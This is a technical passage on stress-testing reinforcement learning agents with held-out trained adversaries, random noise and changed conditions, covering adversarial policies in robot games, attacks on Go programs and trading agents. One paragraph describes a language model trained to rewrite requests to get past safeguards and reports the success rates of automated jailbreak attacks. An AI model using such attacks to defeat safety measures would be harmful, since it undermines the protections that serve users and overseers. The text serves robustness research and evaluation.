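Evidence is mixed on whether such methods produce policies that are hard to exploit. *UC-PSRO* (2026), on simulated drone swarms, first measured a roughly tenfold advantage in exploitability over a standard multi-agent method. The advantage disappeared after a correction to the reward led the policies to actually attempt the mission, with estimates of 0.24 ± 0.31 for the population method and −0.39 ± 1.08 for the standard one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that almost all the policies trained with an opponent were harder to exploit than one trained alone. But a new PPO agent trained against the frozen PSRO policy still succeeded 97% of the time in one position and 88% in the other.

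## Testing against a newly trained adversary

The PPO agent that beat the frozen PSRO policy was a held-out adversary, meaning that the protagonist did not face it in training. It was trained only to find weaknesses in that policy. Short of a mathematical proof, training such an adversary is the most direct way to learn how badly a finished protagonist can perform.

### The procedure

A full test has six steps.

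1. Freeze the protagonist, including anything besides its weights that affects its actions, such as how far it looks ahead.
2. State the perturbation class: where the adversary acts, how strongly, and what it can observe.
3. Train new adversaries to minimise the protagonist's return, from several random seeds and with more than one algorithm.
4. Continue until the adversaries stop improving, and save copies along the way.
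5. Select the copy that gives the protagonist the lowest return, and measure that return again on fresh episodes.
6. Report the result together with the number of adversaries and the amount of training each one had.

Freezing the protagonist lets testers use standard reinforcement learning algorithms and is also realistic. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) notes that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

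Several seeds and algorithms are necessary because an adversary can get stuck on a weak attack. It may find a mildly harmful push and lose reward whenever it varies that push slightly, even though a very different push would do far more harm. A run with another seed or algorithm may find the more harmful push.

Measuring the selected adversary again on new episodes removes a bias, because the lowest of many noisy averages is usually too low. Suppose 20 adversaries all hold the protagonist to a true average return of 1,400, returns have a standard deviation of 500 between episodes, and the testers run 25 episodes with each adversary. Each average then has a standard error of 100, and the lowest of the 20 will typically be near 1,210.

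### What the lowest return proves

The return against each new adversary is an upper bound on the worst-case return W(μ), so for any adversaries ν₁, …, νₙ from the perturbation class,

W(μ) ≤ the lowest of J(μ, ν₁), …, J(μ, νₙ).

Suppose a walker scores 3,000 undisturbed and 2,100, 1,800 and 1,400 against three new adversaries. Its true worst case is at most 1,400. It is exactly 1,400 if the third adversary is a best response, but it could be, say, 200 if a stronger one exists. Apart from measurement error, these scores disprove any claim that the walker scores at least 2,000 under every disturbance in the class, but they don't settle whether it always scores at least 1,000.

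Training an adversary can therefore prove that the agent has a weakness, but not that it has none. If all three adversaries had left the walker with 2,950, its worst case could still be 200, because the three training runs might have missed the disturbance that causes it.

The lowest return found in testing is an upper bound on the protagonist's worst-case return, and more testing can only lower it. A protagonist that its designers attacked for a month may therefore have a worse published score than one they attacked for an afternoon, even if it is more robust. Comparing the lowest returns of two protagonists makes sense only if both faced equally thorough attacks, and even then it compares two upper bounds. Running the same attack on an agent with ordinary training provides a useful control. If the new adversaries can't lower that agent's return either, the attack is probably too weak to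 reveal much about the robust one.

The test also gives a lower bound on exploitability, but only if the testers know a lower bound on the best worst-case return. If they could prove that some other policy always scores at least 2,000, the walker's exploitability would be at least 600. In a symmetric game, where both players have the same options and are equally likely to move first, the testers already know that the value of the game is an even chance of winning. A policy that loses 97% of its games to some opponent therefore has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points.

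### How a test comes out too weak

An adversary with too little training is a poor opponent. A flat learning curve is some evidence that more training wouldn't help, but the curve can also be flat because the adversary is stuck.

The adversary's reward can also be wrong for a test. Some training methods penalize the adversary for using force or, like RACER, reduce its incentive to attack when the protagonist is about to fall. An adversary that keeps such terms during a test will attack less strongly than it could, so testers should remove them unless the claim under test is about penalized disturbances. A reward can also be too rare to learn from. If an adversary earns reward only by winning and never wins, all its attempts earn the same reward, and it can't learn which ones came closer to succeeding.

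Missing information can also weaken the adversary. Suppose a walker uses a memory of recent pushes to brace itself for a while after each one. An adversary that observes only the walker's current position may not be able to tell when the walker has stopped bracing. It needs access to the walker's memory, or a memory of its own.

Some tests reuse the adversary from co-training, as a trading study covered later does. The protagonist has already adapted to that adversary, so a high return against it is little more than a training score. Adversaries from other training runs, which Vinitsky and colleagues use in their swap test, are new to the protagonist but were not trained to exploit it.

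### Opponents that win by falling over

Early attacks on deep reinforcement learning altered the agent's input directly. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos, 2017), calculated alterations were about ten times as effective as random noise. Gleave and colleagues asked whether an opponent could do similar damage just by acting in the same environment, as another driver or player would.

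Gleave and colleagues attacked published policies for two-player games between simulated robots. The policies had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps against earlier versions of their opponents, which was meant to make them robust. For each frozen policy, the researchers trained five adversaries with PPO from different seeds, kept the best, and recorded its results over 1,000 games. Each adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Its training took about eight hours on four processor cores and lasted 20 million steps, less than 3% of the attacked policy's total.

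In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. It lay on the ground in contorted positions the whole time, and the runner fell over without being touched. Opponents that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1% of games, so facing an unfamiliar opponent wasn't enough to make the runner fail.

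To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues replaced its view of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. With this change, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary but lost 78% against the ordinary blocker. The adversary's posture must therefore have caused the falls through what the runner observed. This is close to an observation attack, except that the adversary can only produce observations that are possible for a real body.

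The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where an adversary that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and the first of three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games. The best ordinary opponents won more, so those adversaries can't have been best responses. A tester looking for the lowest return should therefore include every available opponent.

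The adversaries did even worse when the robots were four-legged rather than humanoid. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is harder to attack when the adversary controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes (15 for the four-legged robots, compared with 24 for the humanoids). This is plausible, but four-legged robots are also harder to topple. Either way, a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness.

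In the same experiments, Gleave and colleagues tried a simple defence. They trained the runner further against the adversary, whose win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to beat the ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both did better, although the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. They then trained a new adversary against each of these runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, using a different method, which was to lie on the ground and trip the runner. The extra training may have removed the original weakness, but testing only with the original adversary would have made the runner seem robust to attack in general.

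### Learned attacks on observations

The same procedure works for an adversary that falsifies the agent's observations. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the adversary is a neural network that takes the true state s as input and outputs a change Δ. The program clips s + Δ to the permitted set B(s) and passes the result to the frozen agent. The agent acts, the simulator returns a reward r, and the adversary receives −r. The attack doesn't need the agent's weights or gradients, because the agent is part of the adversary's environment.

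Earlier attacks optimized proxies for lowering the agent's return. One looks for the false reading that changes the agent's action the most, but a large change isn't necessarily harmful. On the four-legged Ant, this attack reduced an ordinary PPO agent's return to 1,759, while the learned adversary reduced it to −872 under the same limit on changes to the readings. The negative return means the robot was walking backwards.

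The next table gives average returns over 50 episodes for agents trained with ordinary PPO and agents trained with the smoothing penalty, which discourages them from acting differently on similar readings. The fifth column gives the lowest return under any of four earlier attacks.

| Task | Agent | Undisturbed | Random noise | Strongest earlier attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
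| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper | Smoothed | 3,705 | 2,710 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | Ordinary | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d | Smoothed | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
| Ant | Ordinary | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant | Smoothed | 4,292 | 4,986 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | Ordinary | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah | Smoothed | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

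The learned adversary lowered the bound in every row. On Walker2d, it lowered the upper bound on the smoothed agent's worst case from about 3,700 under the earlier attacks to about 2,900, and a stronger attack could lower it again.

Which agent seems better also depends on the test. On HalfCheetah, the ordinary agent leads by 5,486 to 3,619 under random noise but trails by nearly 3,700 points against the learned adversary. The same reversal occurs on Ant.

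The same paper came close to the full procedure when it used these attacks to test agents that had trained with an adversary. For each training method, it attacked 21 agents with six types of attack and reported the result for the agent with the median robustness. Two of the attack types have adjustable settings, so each agent faced hundreds of adversaries. An agent's score was the lowest return that any of them produced.

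Training against a weak adversary helped little. Agents trained against an older attack based on estimated returns had a lowest return of 291 on Hopper, compared with 636 for ordinary training, and −672 on Ant, compared with −872. Co-training with a learned adversary worked better on most tasks, but it did not make the Ant agent robust to a new adversary of much the same kind. That agent scored 4,894 undisturbed but only 33 under attack. Using a network with memory raised the score under attack to 716, and adding the smoothing penalty as well raised it to 3,765.

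### Superhuman Go programs

The agents in these experiments were not especially good at their tasks, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The perturbation class was the set of legal moves.

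Wang and colleagues trained an adversary in games against a frozen KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so training began with older, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones whenever the adversary won often enough.

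The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It set up positions in which KataGo passed too early, ending the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had trained with. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) objects that people normally remove stones with no hope of survival before scoring, in which case the adversary would have lost.

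This adversary won far less often when it lacked an accurate model of KataGo's search. Its own search normally assumes that KataGo plays straight from its network without looking ahead. Against KataGo with 8 visits, it won 15% of games with this mistaken assumption and 88% when it simulated KataGo's search exactly.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevents KataGo from passing while the result can still change. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. But when they trained another adversary, it learned to exploit a weakness that doesn't depend on the scoring rules. It leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures all of it. KataGo's network misjudges such rings, and the program often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the capture.

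This second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer. (With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.) The adversary used 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, and it lost to human amateurs, so it hadn't become a better Go player than KataGo.

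Two other Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, lost only 6.1% and 3.5% of their games to the same adversary, but both had the weakness it exploited. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and beat Leela Zero with it, and other people later used it against ELF OpenGo. The adversary was badly adapted to these programs because it had trained only against KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict their moves. A tester who saw only its low win rates could have mistaken them for a sign of robustness.

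Lan and colleagues tested Go programs without training an adversary. They searched for places on the board where one or two extra stones make no real difference to the game, and checked whether adding them made a program choose a losing move. They used a strong program with 800 search simulations to judge whether the extra stones mattered. With two added stones, the method misled KataGo running 50 simulations in 58% of the recorded games they used. Human amateurs confirmed the mistake in 90% of the examples they checked.

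Adding stones to the board tests KataGo against a different class of perturbation. Wang and colleagues object that a real opponent can't add stones of both colours, and that someone who could choose KataGo's moves would have much easier ways to win. Their objection limits what the result implies about matches, but the result does show that KataGo's network can evaluate simple positions incorrectly.

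### Go programs with defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network with 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

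Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued these tests on later versions of KataGo and on two defences of their own. The first defence was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, the defended program trained until it stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the updated program. The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, to test whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a transformer can relate distant points directly.

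The table shows how often new adversaries beat each program.

| Program | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Started from an early adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Started from an early adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
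| After nine rounds | Continued from the eighth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences held. In the attack without a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from recapturing. The transformer's result suggests that convolutional networks aren't the cause, although Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better. They suspect the cause is training a program against itself, because it may never meet the positions that expose its mistakes.

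The nine rounds are the clearest case for using a held-out adversary. The final program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries from the first eight rounds, so a test that reused them would have revealed almost no weakness. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits had never played any of the intermediate programs, and it took less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the final program.

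That adversary stopped improving with a win rate of only 4% at 4,096 visits, but the adversary that continued from the eighth round, with a larger budget, won 42% of games even when the program had 16 times as much search. A tester who relied on the weaker adversary alone might have wrongly concluded that the program was safe with enough search. Three of the adversaries from the middle rounds also did poorly against the programs they trained to beat, which could be mistaken for unusual robustness in those programs. The final adversary beat all three programs, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck.

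The defences did make attacks take more computation, and Tseng and colleagues propose using the computation needed to beat a program as a measure of its robustness. This is useful for judging practical risk, but it has the same asymmetry as the return. A successful attack shows that a given amount of computation is enough, but a failed attack doesn't show that the amount is too small, because another algorithm might succeed with less. Thorough testing also took a lot of computation, with the adversaries in the nine rounds needing 18 times as much for training as the defended programs.

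### Language models that play both sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies co-training to language models. A single model acts as both the attacker, which rewrites requests to get past safeguards, and the defender, which answers them, while a separate model judges the results. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium would respond safely to every prompt, according to the judge, but there is no guarantee that training reaches one. They tested the finished defenders on fixed sets of prompts and against three automated attack methods that adapt to the model they attack. For the largest model, the success rates of these attacks fell from 76% to 66%, from 22% to 11% and from 17% to 11%. Training hadn't used these methods, so the improvement extends beyond the defender's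 own training partner. But the main tests don't include a new attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the finished defender, the kind of attacker that beat the defended Go programs. Liu and colleagues did train an attacker against a fixed model for another comparison, so the same method could presumably be used for this test.

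## Testing with random opponents, noise and changed conditions

Training a new adversary for every finished agent is slow, and the adversary may stop improving too early. Faster tests use disturbances that don't adapt to the agent, such as an opponent that moves at random, noise on the sensors, or a simulator with different physical settings.

### Zero-intelligence traders

A zero-intelligence opponent acts at random within the rules, without learning or pursuing a goal. The name comes from economics, where Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in an experimental market with programs that submitted random bids and offers. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices and trade when a bid is at least as high as an asking price. Some programs could name any price. Others had a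 budget constraint that kept buyers from bidding more than the good was worth to them and sellers from asking for less than its cost.

Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, which is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest gain possible. The budget constraint alone brought it close to 100%, which LiCalzi (2011) describes as similar to the level human subjects reach. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and doesn't depend on the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

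A small market shows how this can happen. Two buyers value a good at 10 and 6, two sellers have costs of 4 and 8, and each wants to trade one unit. The largest possible gain is 6, when only the first buyer and the first seller trade. Suppose random pairs meet, buyers bid anything from 0 up to their value, and sellers ask for anything from their cost up to 12. The best pair can agree on a wide range of prices (4 to 10), so it trades first about 71% of the time. Otherwise, two less valuable trades produce a total gain of 4. Average efficiency is about 90%, although no trader is trying to do well. If the traders could accept losses, all four would eventually trade, and efficiency would be 67%.

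Efficiency doesn't guarantee accurate prices. In this market, the best pair gains 6 in total whether it trades at 4.50 or at 9.50. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten showed that the average price among zero-intelligence traders can be far from the theoretical equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric.

Economists also disagree about the budget constraint, which stops traders from accepting a loss. Gode and Sunder treat it as discipline that the market imposes, but a trader that never accepts a loss is already behaving fairly sensibly. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* argues on these grounds that zero-intelligence traders are more rational than previously believed. The market's rules therefore deserve less credit if the constraint is part of the trader's behavior rather than a market rule.

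Researchers who build market simulators later used these traders to supply a steady stream of background orders. They then study what changes when they add a market maker, which continually offers both to buy and to sell, or replace continuous trading with periodic auctions. Random traders are convenient because they are simple and favour no particular strategy. But Brandouy, Corelli and colleagues (2012), in *A re-examination of the “zero is enough” hypothesis*, warn that such traders reproduce typical market patterns only qualitatively and have no quantitative predictive power. An agent's profit against them is therefore a poor forecast of its profit in a real market. Repeating the test with a random trader in the agent's place is also useful, since the market's structure may account for part of the agent's score.

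### What a random opponent rarely does

Suppose an agent fails only when its opponent plays one particular sequence of five moves, with ten options for each move. A random opponent produces that sequence on average once in 100,000 attempts. If each episode allows one attempt, a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 1% chance of including the sequence, and a tester would need about 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance. A trained adversary that has found the sequence can play it every time.

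The adversary may also have difficulty finding the five-move sequence. If the agent's return doesn't fall until the fifth move, the adversary gets no reward until it has found the whole sequence, so it may need as many attempts as the random opponent. But if each correct move does some harm, the adversary can find the moves one at a time, in at most 50 attempts. Training an adversary is therefore most useful when damage builds up gradually.

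A test without failures puts a statistical upper limit on the agent's failure rate. If the agent fails with probability p in each independent episode, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 episodes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.003, so we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. After n episodes without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 episodes.

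This limit applies only to the opponent used in the test. In the five-move example, the agent fails in 0.001% of episodes against the random opponent and in every episode against an adversary that knows the sequence. A thousand episodes without a failure against the random opponent don't show how often the agent would fail against the adversary. The calculation also requires random, independent episodes. If the agent passes 1,000 evenly spaced combinations of mass and friction, the 0.3% limit doesn't follow, because the tester didn't choose them at random. Even a valid limit of 0.3% may be too high, since a robot that does its task 1,000 times a day could fail three times a day.

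Random tests still have advantages. They take little compute because they require no adversary training, and a tester can repeat them exactly by reusing the random seeds. Every agent then faces the same disturbances, which makes small differences between agents easier to detect. Random tests may also resemble ordinary use better than a worst case does. The wind a delivery robot meets does not depend on the robot's weaknesses, so its average return over typical winds may predict its daily performance better than its return against a trained adversary. This works only if the winds in the test are as strong and as frequent as those outside.

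### Noise on observations and actions

In a noise test, the program adds random errors to the agent's sensor readings or motor commands. The tester chooses how large the errors are and how they vary over time. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust training methods with a benchmark for testing them, offers several kinds of noise. One scales each error to the normal spread of the reading, which is sensible because an error of 0.1 might be trivial for a speed and serious for an angle. Another draws an error once and holds it for the whole episode, much like the error from a miscalibrated sensor. Errors that change at every step partly cancel out, so a test that uses only those will miss most problems with miscalibrated sensors.

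An agent's score under noise also depends on whether it trained with that noise, so the score is hard to interpret unless the tester states what noise the agent had in training. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of more than 60 tasks that can disturb the agent's observations, rewards, actions or environment, throughout training or only in the test. They trained PPO agents on HalfCheetah and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observed states or the actions. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the agents had not trained with it.

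Gu and colleagues also had a language model choose the disturbances. The model received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and it returned a false state for the agent to observe. On Ant, this reduced a PPO agent's performance more than uniform random noise did, with both kinds of disturbance limited to values between 0.2 and 0.8. So the uniform noise was clearly not the worst case within those limits. The language model may not have found the worst case either, because it had no training against the agent. (Even the random version was harsher than ordinary noise, since values between 0.2 and 0.8 are always positive and add a steady bias of about 0.5.)

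### Choosing and reporting changed conditions

A parameter grid tests the agent under evenly spaced combinations of physical settings. *RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), provides grids that vary up to three masses and frictions in simulated robots. With ten values per parameter, a grid grows from 1,000 combinations for three parameters to a million for six.

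The ranges should come from measurements where possible. In one test, Chen and colleagues used a policy that controls a two-armed robot from camera images. Logs from the real robot showed a delay of 83 milliseconds and errors of 0.020 radians in the commands. They placed both values at the second of four severity levels, so the test included conditions milder and harsher than the real ones.

Measurements also help because the size of a change can be a misleading guide to its effect on performance. The strongest blur altered the camera images by only 13% but cut the policy's performance to a third of its undisturbed level. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much and had almost no effect on performance.

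Some test conditions should be outside anything the agent met in training. Chen and colleagues tested each policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid under conditions inside the training ranges, at their edges and beyond them. The table gives some of the ranges for the methods that vary conditions during training.

| Condition | Range in training | Test beyond the range |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 |
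| Mass of each body part | 0.7 to 1.3 times standard | 1.5 times standard |
| Noise in the motor torques | Up to 10% of the limit | 20% of the limit |
| Delay before an action | 20 to 60 milliseconds | 80 milliseconds |

A condition counts as unseen only if the designers also avoid using it in their own decisions. If they choose a learning rate because it gives the best score at a delay of 80 milliseconds, that delay is no longer a fair test.

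The tester should also report the undisturbed score. Suppose one walker scores 2,000 with both its normal torso and a heavier one, while another scores 4,000 and 2,500. The second loses more than a third of its score but still does better in both conditions. A test grid may not include the undisturbed robot. For example, the RRLS grids for Hopper vary the torso mass from 0.1 to 3.0, but the standard mass is 3.53.

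An average over all test conditions can hide one in which the agent always fails, so a report should also give the lowest scores, the number of failures and the spread between training runs. It may need more than one measure of success too. Chen and colleagues tested robot arms on a drawer-opening task. An arm trained with domain randomisation and one trained with a method that also penalises unsafe behaviour both succeeded 99.6% of the time. But the first arm exceeded the joint strain limit in every episode, while the second stayed within it in 84% of episodes.

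### Results from the benchmarks

Until recently, most groups tested their methods under their own conditions, which made results hard to compare. The shared benchmarks RRLS and Robust Gymnasium are meant to fix this, but the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes both as young, with limited adoption.

Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on five robots, using the grids with three parameters. They trained each method ten times for five million steps. All five methods build on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control. M2TD3 trains an adversary that chooses the physical parameters. The table gives scores averaged over the robots, on a scale where ordinary TD3 is 0 and M2TD3 is 1.

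| Method | Lowest score on the grid | Average over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Action blending | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |

Compared with ordinary training, RARL raised the lowest score but reduced the average. Domain randomisation had the best average, which Zouitine and colleagues expected because it trains for average performance. Its lowest score was also higher than RARL's on three of the five robots, but not on Ant or a humanoid that has to stand up. The results varied widely between runs, particularly for the humanoid, so the ranking is less certain than it appears in the table.

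Zouitine and colleagues call the lowest score on the grid the worst-case performance, but the agent may score lower at a setting between grid points or when a setting changes during the run.

In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust methods and six standard ones under 220 changed conditions, grouped by severity into four levels. On Hopper, for example, gravity differed from normal by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the most severe. They trained each method five times and ran 20 episodes per condition. Scores were scaled so that 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 an expert one. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew. The robust methods scored higher than the standard ones at every level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest to 5.1 at the most severe.

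Part of this lead may come from longer training. The two online methods that train against false observations ran for about five million steps, while ordinary PPO ran for two million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original experiments on these methods had it too.

Separate tests on Hopper showed that a method's intended purpose doesn't reliably predict where it works best. Among the online methods, one designed for false observations did best when either observations or actions were disturbed. Domain randomisation did best when the physics changed and when actions were delayed.

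The 220 conditions change only one factor at a time, so Chen and colleagues also tried several together. They tested the strongest online method and the strongest offline one, which learns from recorded data, on Hopper with changed friction, mass and motor strength, occasional pushes, noisy torques and delayed actions. A delay of only 8 to 16 milliseconds by itself reduced the score by about two-thirds, because a hopping robot that reacts late falls over. With everything combined, both methods scored less than half as much as they did undisturbed, and worse than under any single change. An agent that passes each test separately may therefore fail when two or three mild problems occur at once.

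### Random and learned disturbances on an aircraft

Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, compared training under random disturbances with training against an adversary. They simulated an uncrewed aeroplane with a wingspan of about two metres, which had to follow looping paths in winds of 3 to 7 metres per second, with added gusts. The adversary altered the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments on the aircraft. The researchers used flight data to limit the size and rate of these changes, and applied the same limits to the random disturbances.

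Marquis and colleagues tested all the learned controllers against one adversary, which they had trained against a separate, conventional controller. The adversary hadn't adapted to any of the learned controllers, so the test didn't favour any of them, but an adversary trained against each one would probably have disrupted it more. They trained four controllers for each row of the table and flew each one 1,000 times. The last column shows the average of the largest error in each flight.

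| Disturbance in training | Training iterations | Average distance from the path | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

Adversarial training gave the worst results after 100 iterations and the best after 500, so stopping early would have led to the opposite conclusion. Marquis and colleagues think the shorter runs had not converged, because the controller had to learn to fly while the adversary was also learning. Each group had only four controllers, which is a small sample despite the thousands of flights. Still, each of the four controllers trained longest against the adversary had a smaller average maximum error (between 5.78 and 6.76 metres) than any of the eight trained with random disturbances.

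The difference is clearest in the worst flights, which would matter more than the averages to someone who has to keep an aircraft away from buildings. After 500 iterations, the average error was only 15% lower with adversarial training than with random training. But controllers in the other three groups sometimes strayed as far as 25 metres from the path, while those in the best group rarely went beyond 15 metres.

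Marquis and colleagues then trained a new controller against an adversary for 1,000 iterations and tested it under both kinds of disturbance. Its average error was 2.29 metres under random disturbances and 2.77 metres under adversarial ones, compared with 4.98 and 5.96 metres for the conventional controller. For both controllers, the error was about a sixth smaller under random disturbances. In an example flight, the adversary tended to hold the coefficients at their limits. All the flights were simulated, and Marquis and colleagues caution that different rewards or settings could produce different results.

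## Trading agents under both tests

Some traders in financial markets try to profit at an agent's expense, but many more take no notice of it, so both kinds of test make sense there. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets*, Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal (2021) tested two trading agents, RA2-Q and RA3-Q, against a trained adversary and among zero-intelligence traders, the random bidders that Gode and Sunder introduced. Only RA3-Q had trained with an adversary.

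### The score and the simulator

Gao and colleagues score each agent by its Sharpe ratio, the average profit divided by the standard deviation of the profit. A strategy that earns 100 on average with a standard deviation of 50 has a ratio of 2, while one that earns 150 with a standard deviation of 150 has a ratio of 1. The ratio is higher when profits are steadier, but it doesn't depend on their overall scale, so a trader that loses half its business and earns exactly half as much every day keeps the same ratio.

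The market runs in ABIDES, a simulator that Byrd and Hybinette (2019) modelled on the NASDAQ stock exchange's message system. One program replays recorded orders for a single stock, and the learning agents trade alongside it. Every second, an agent observes its holding and the imbalance between buying and selling volume. It then places a buy or sell order at one of six price levels, or does nothing. Its reward is the change in its portfolio's value since the previous second.

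### A risk-averse learner and a risk-seeking adversary

RA2-Q (risk-averse averaged Q-learning) modifies ordinary Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state. After every step, Q-learning computes the error x, the amount by which the outcome was better or worse than the table predicted, and adjusts the entry in proportion to x. RA2-Q adjusts it in proportion to

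1 − e^(βx),

where β is negative. With β = −1, an outcome 1 better than predicted counts as 0.63 and an outcome 1 worse counts as −1.72, so bad surprises weigh almost three times as much as good ones. If R is the discounted total reward, the policy that RA2-Q aims for maximises approximately

E[R] + (β/2) × variance of R.

RA2-Q also keeps several tables and updates each on a random selection of steps. To choose an action, it takes each action's value from one table and subtracts a multiple of the variance between the tables. Suppose two orders have estimated values of 5 and 4.8, with variances of 1 and 0.1. If the multiplier is 0.5, their adjusted values are 4.5 and 4.75, and RA2-Q picks the second. The tables' values may differ because they have too little data, so this rule penalises unfamiliar orders as well as risky ones.

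RA3-Q (risk-averse adversarial averaged Q-learning) adds an adversary that tries to lower the protagonist's return and raise its variance. The adversary learns in the same way as the protagonist but with the signs reversed, so it gives good surprises more weight than bad ones and adds the variance between its tables instead of subtracting it. This makes it risk-seeking. If its reward is the negative of the protagonist's and its β has the same size, the two objectives add up to zero. Gao and colleagues don't list separate actions for the adversary, so it presumably places the same kinds of order as the protagonist.

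RA2-Q's tables converge to the optimum for its objective if training visits every state infinitely often. RA3-Q has no such guarantee when both players are learning. A third algorithm, RAM-Q, has one because it calculates a Nash equilibrium between the two players' tables at every step. But this calculation takes a lot of computation, each player has to see the other's rewards, and the proof holds only if every equilibrium along the way satisfies strict conditions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions easily fail in training and that a trading market may have no equilibrium of this kind. They didn't include RAM-Q in their experiments.

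RA3-Q avoids the equilibrium calculation by taking the maximum over both players' actions, so each player's update is computed as if the opponent will choose the action that is best for the player being updated. Suppose one order earns 10 if the adversary does nothing and loses 20 if the adversary attacks, while another earns 5 either way. RA3-Q's rule favours the first order, whereas Littman's minimax-Q, which evaluates each action by its worst-case reply, would choose the second. It is therefore unclear why RA3-Q should learn to withstand an adversary, beyond the experience of trading against one.

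### The results and their gaps

The table gives the Sharpe ratios from 80 experiments.

| Agent | With RA3-Q's trained adversary | With zero-intelligence traders |
|---|---|---|
| RA2-Q | 0.5269 | 0.9538 |
| RA3-Q | 0.9347 | 1.0692 |

RA3-Q has the higher ratio in both columns, and Gao and colleagues attribute this to its greater robustness.

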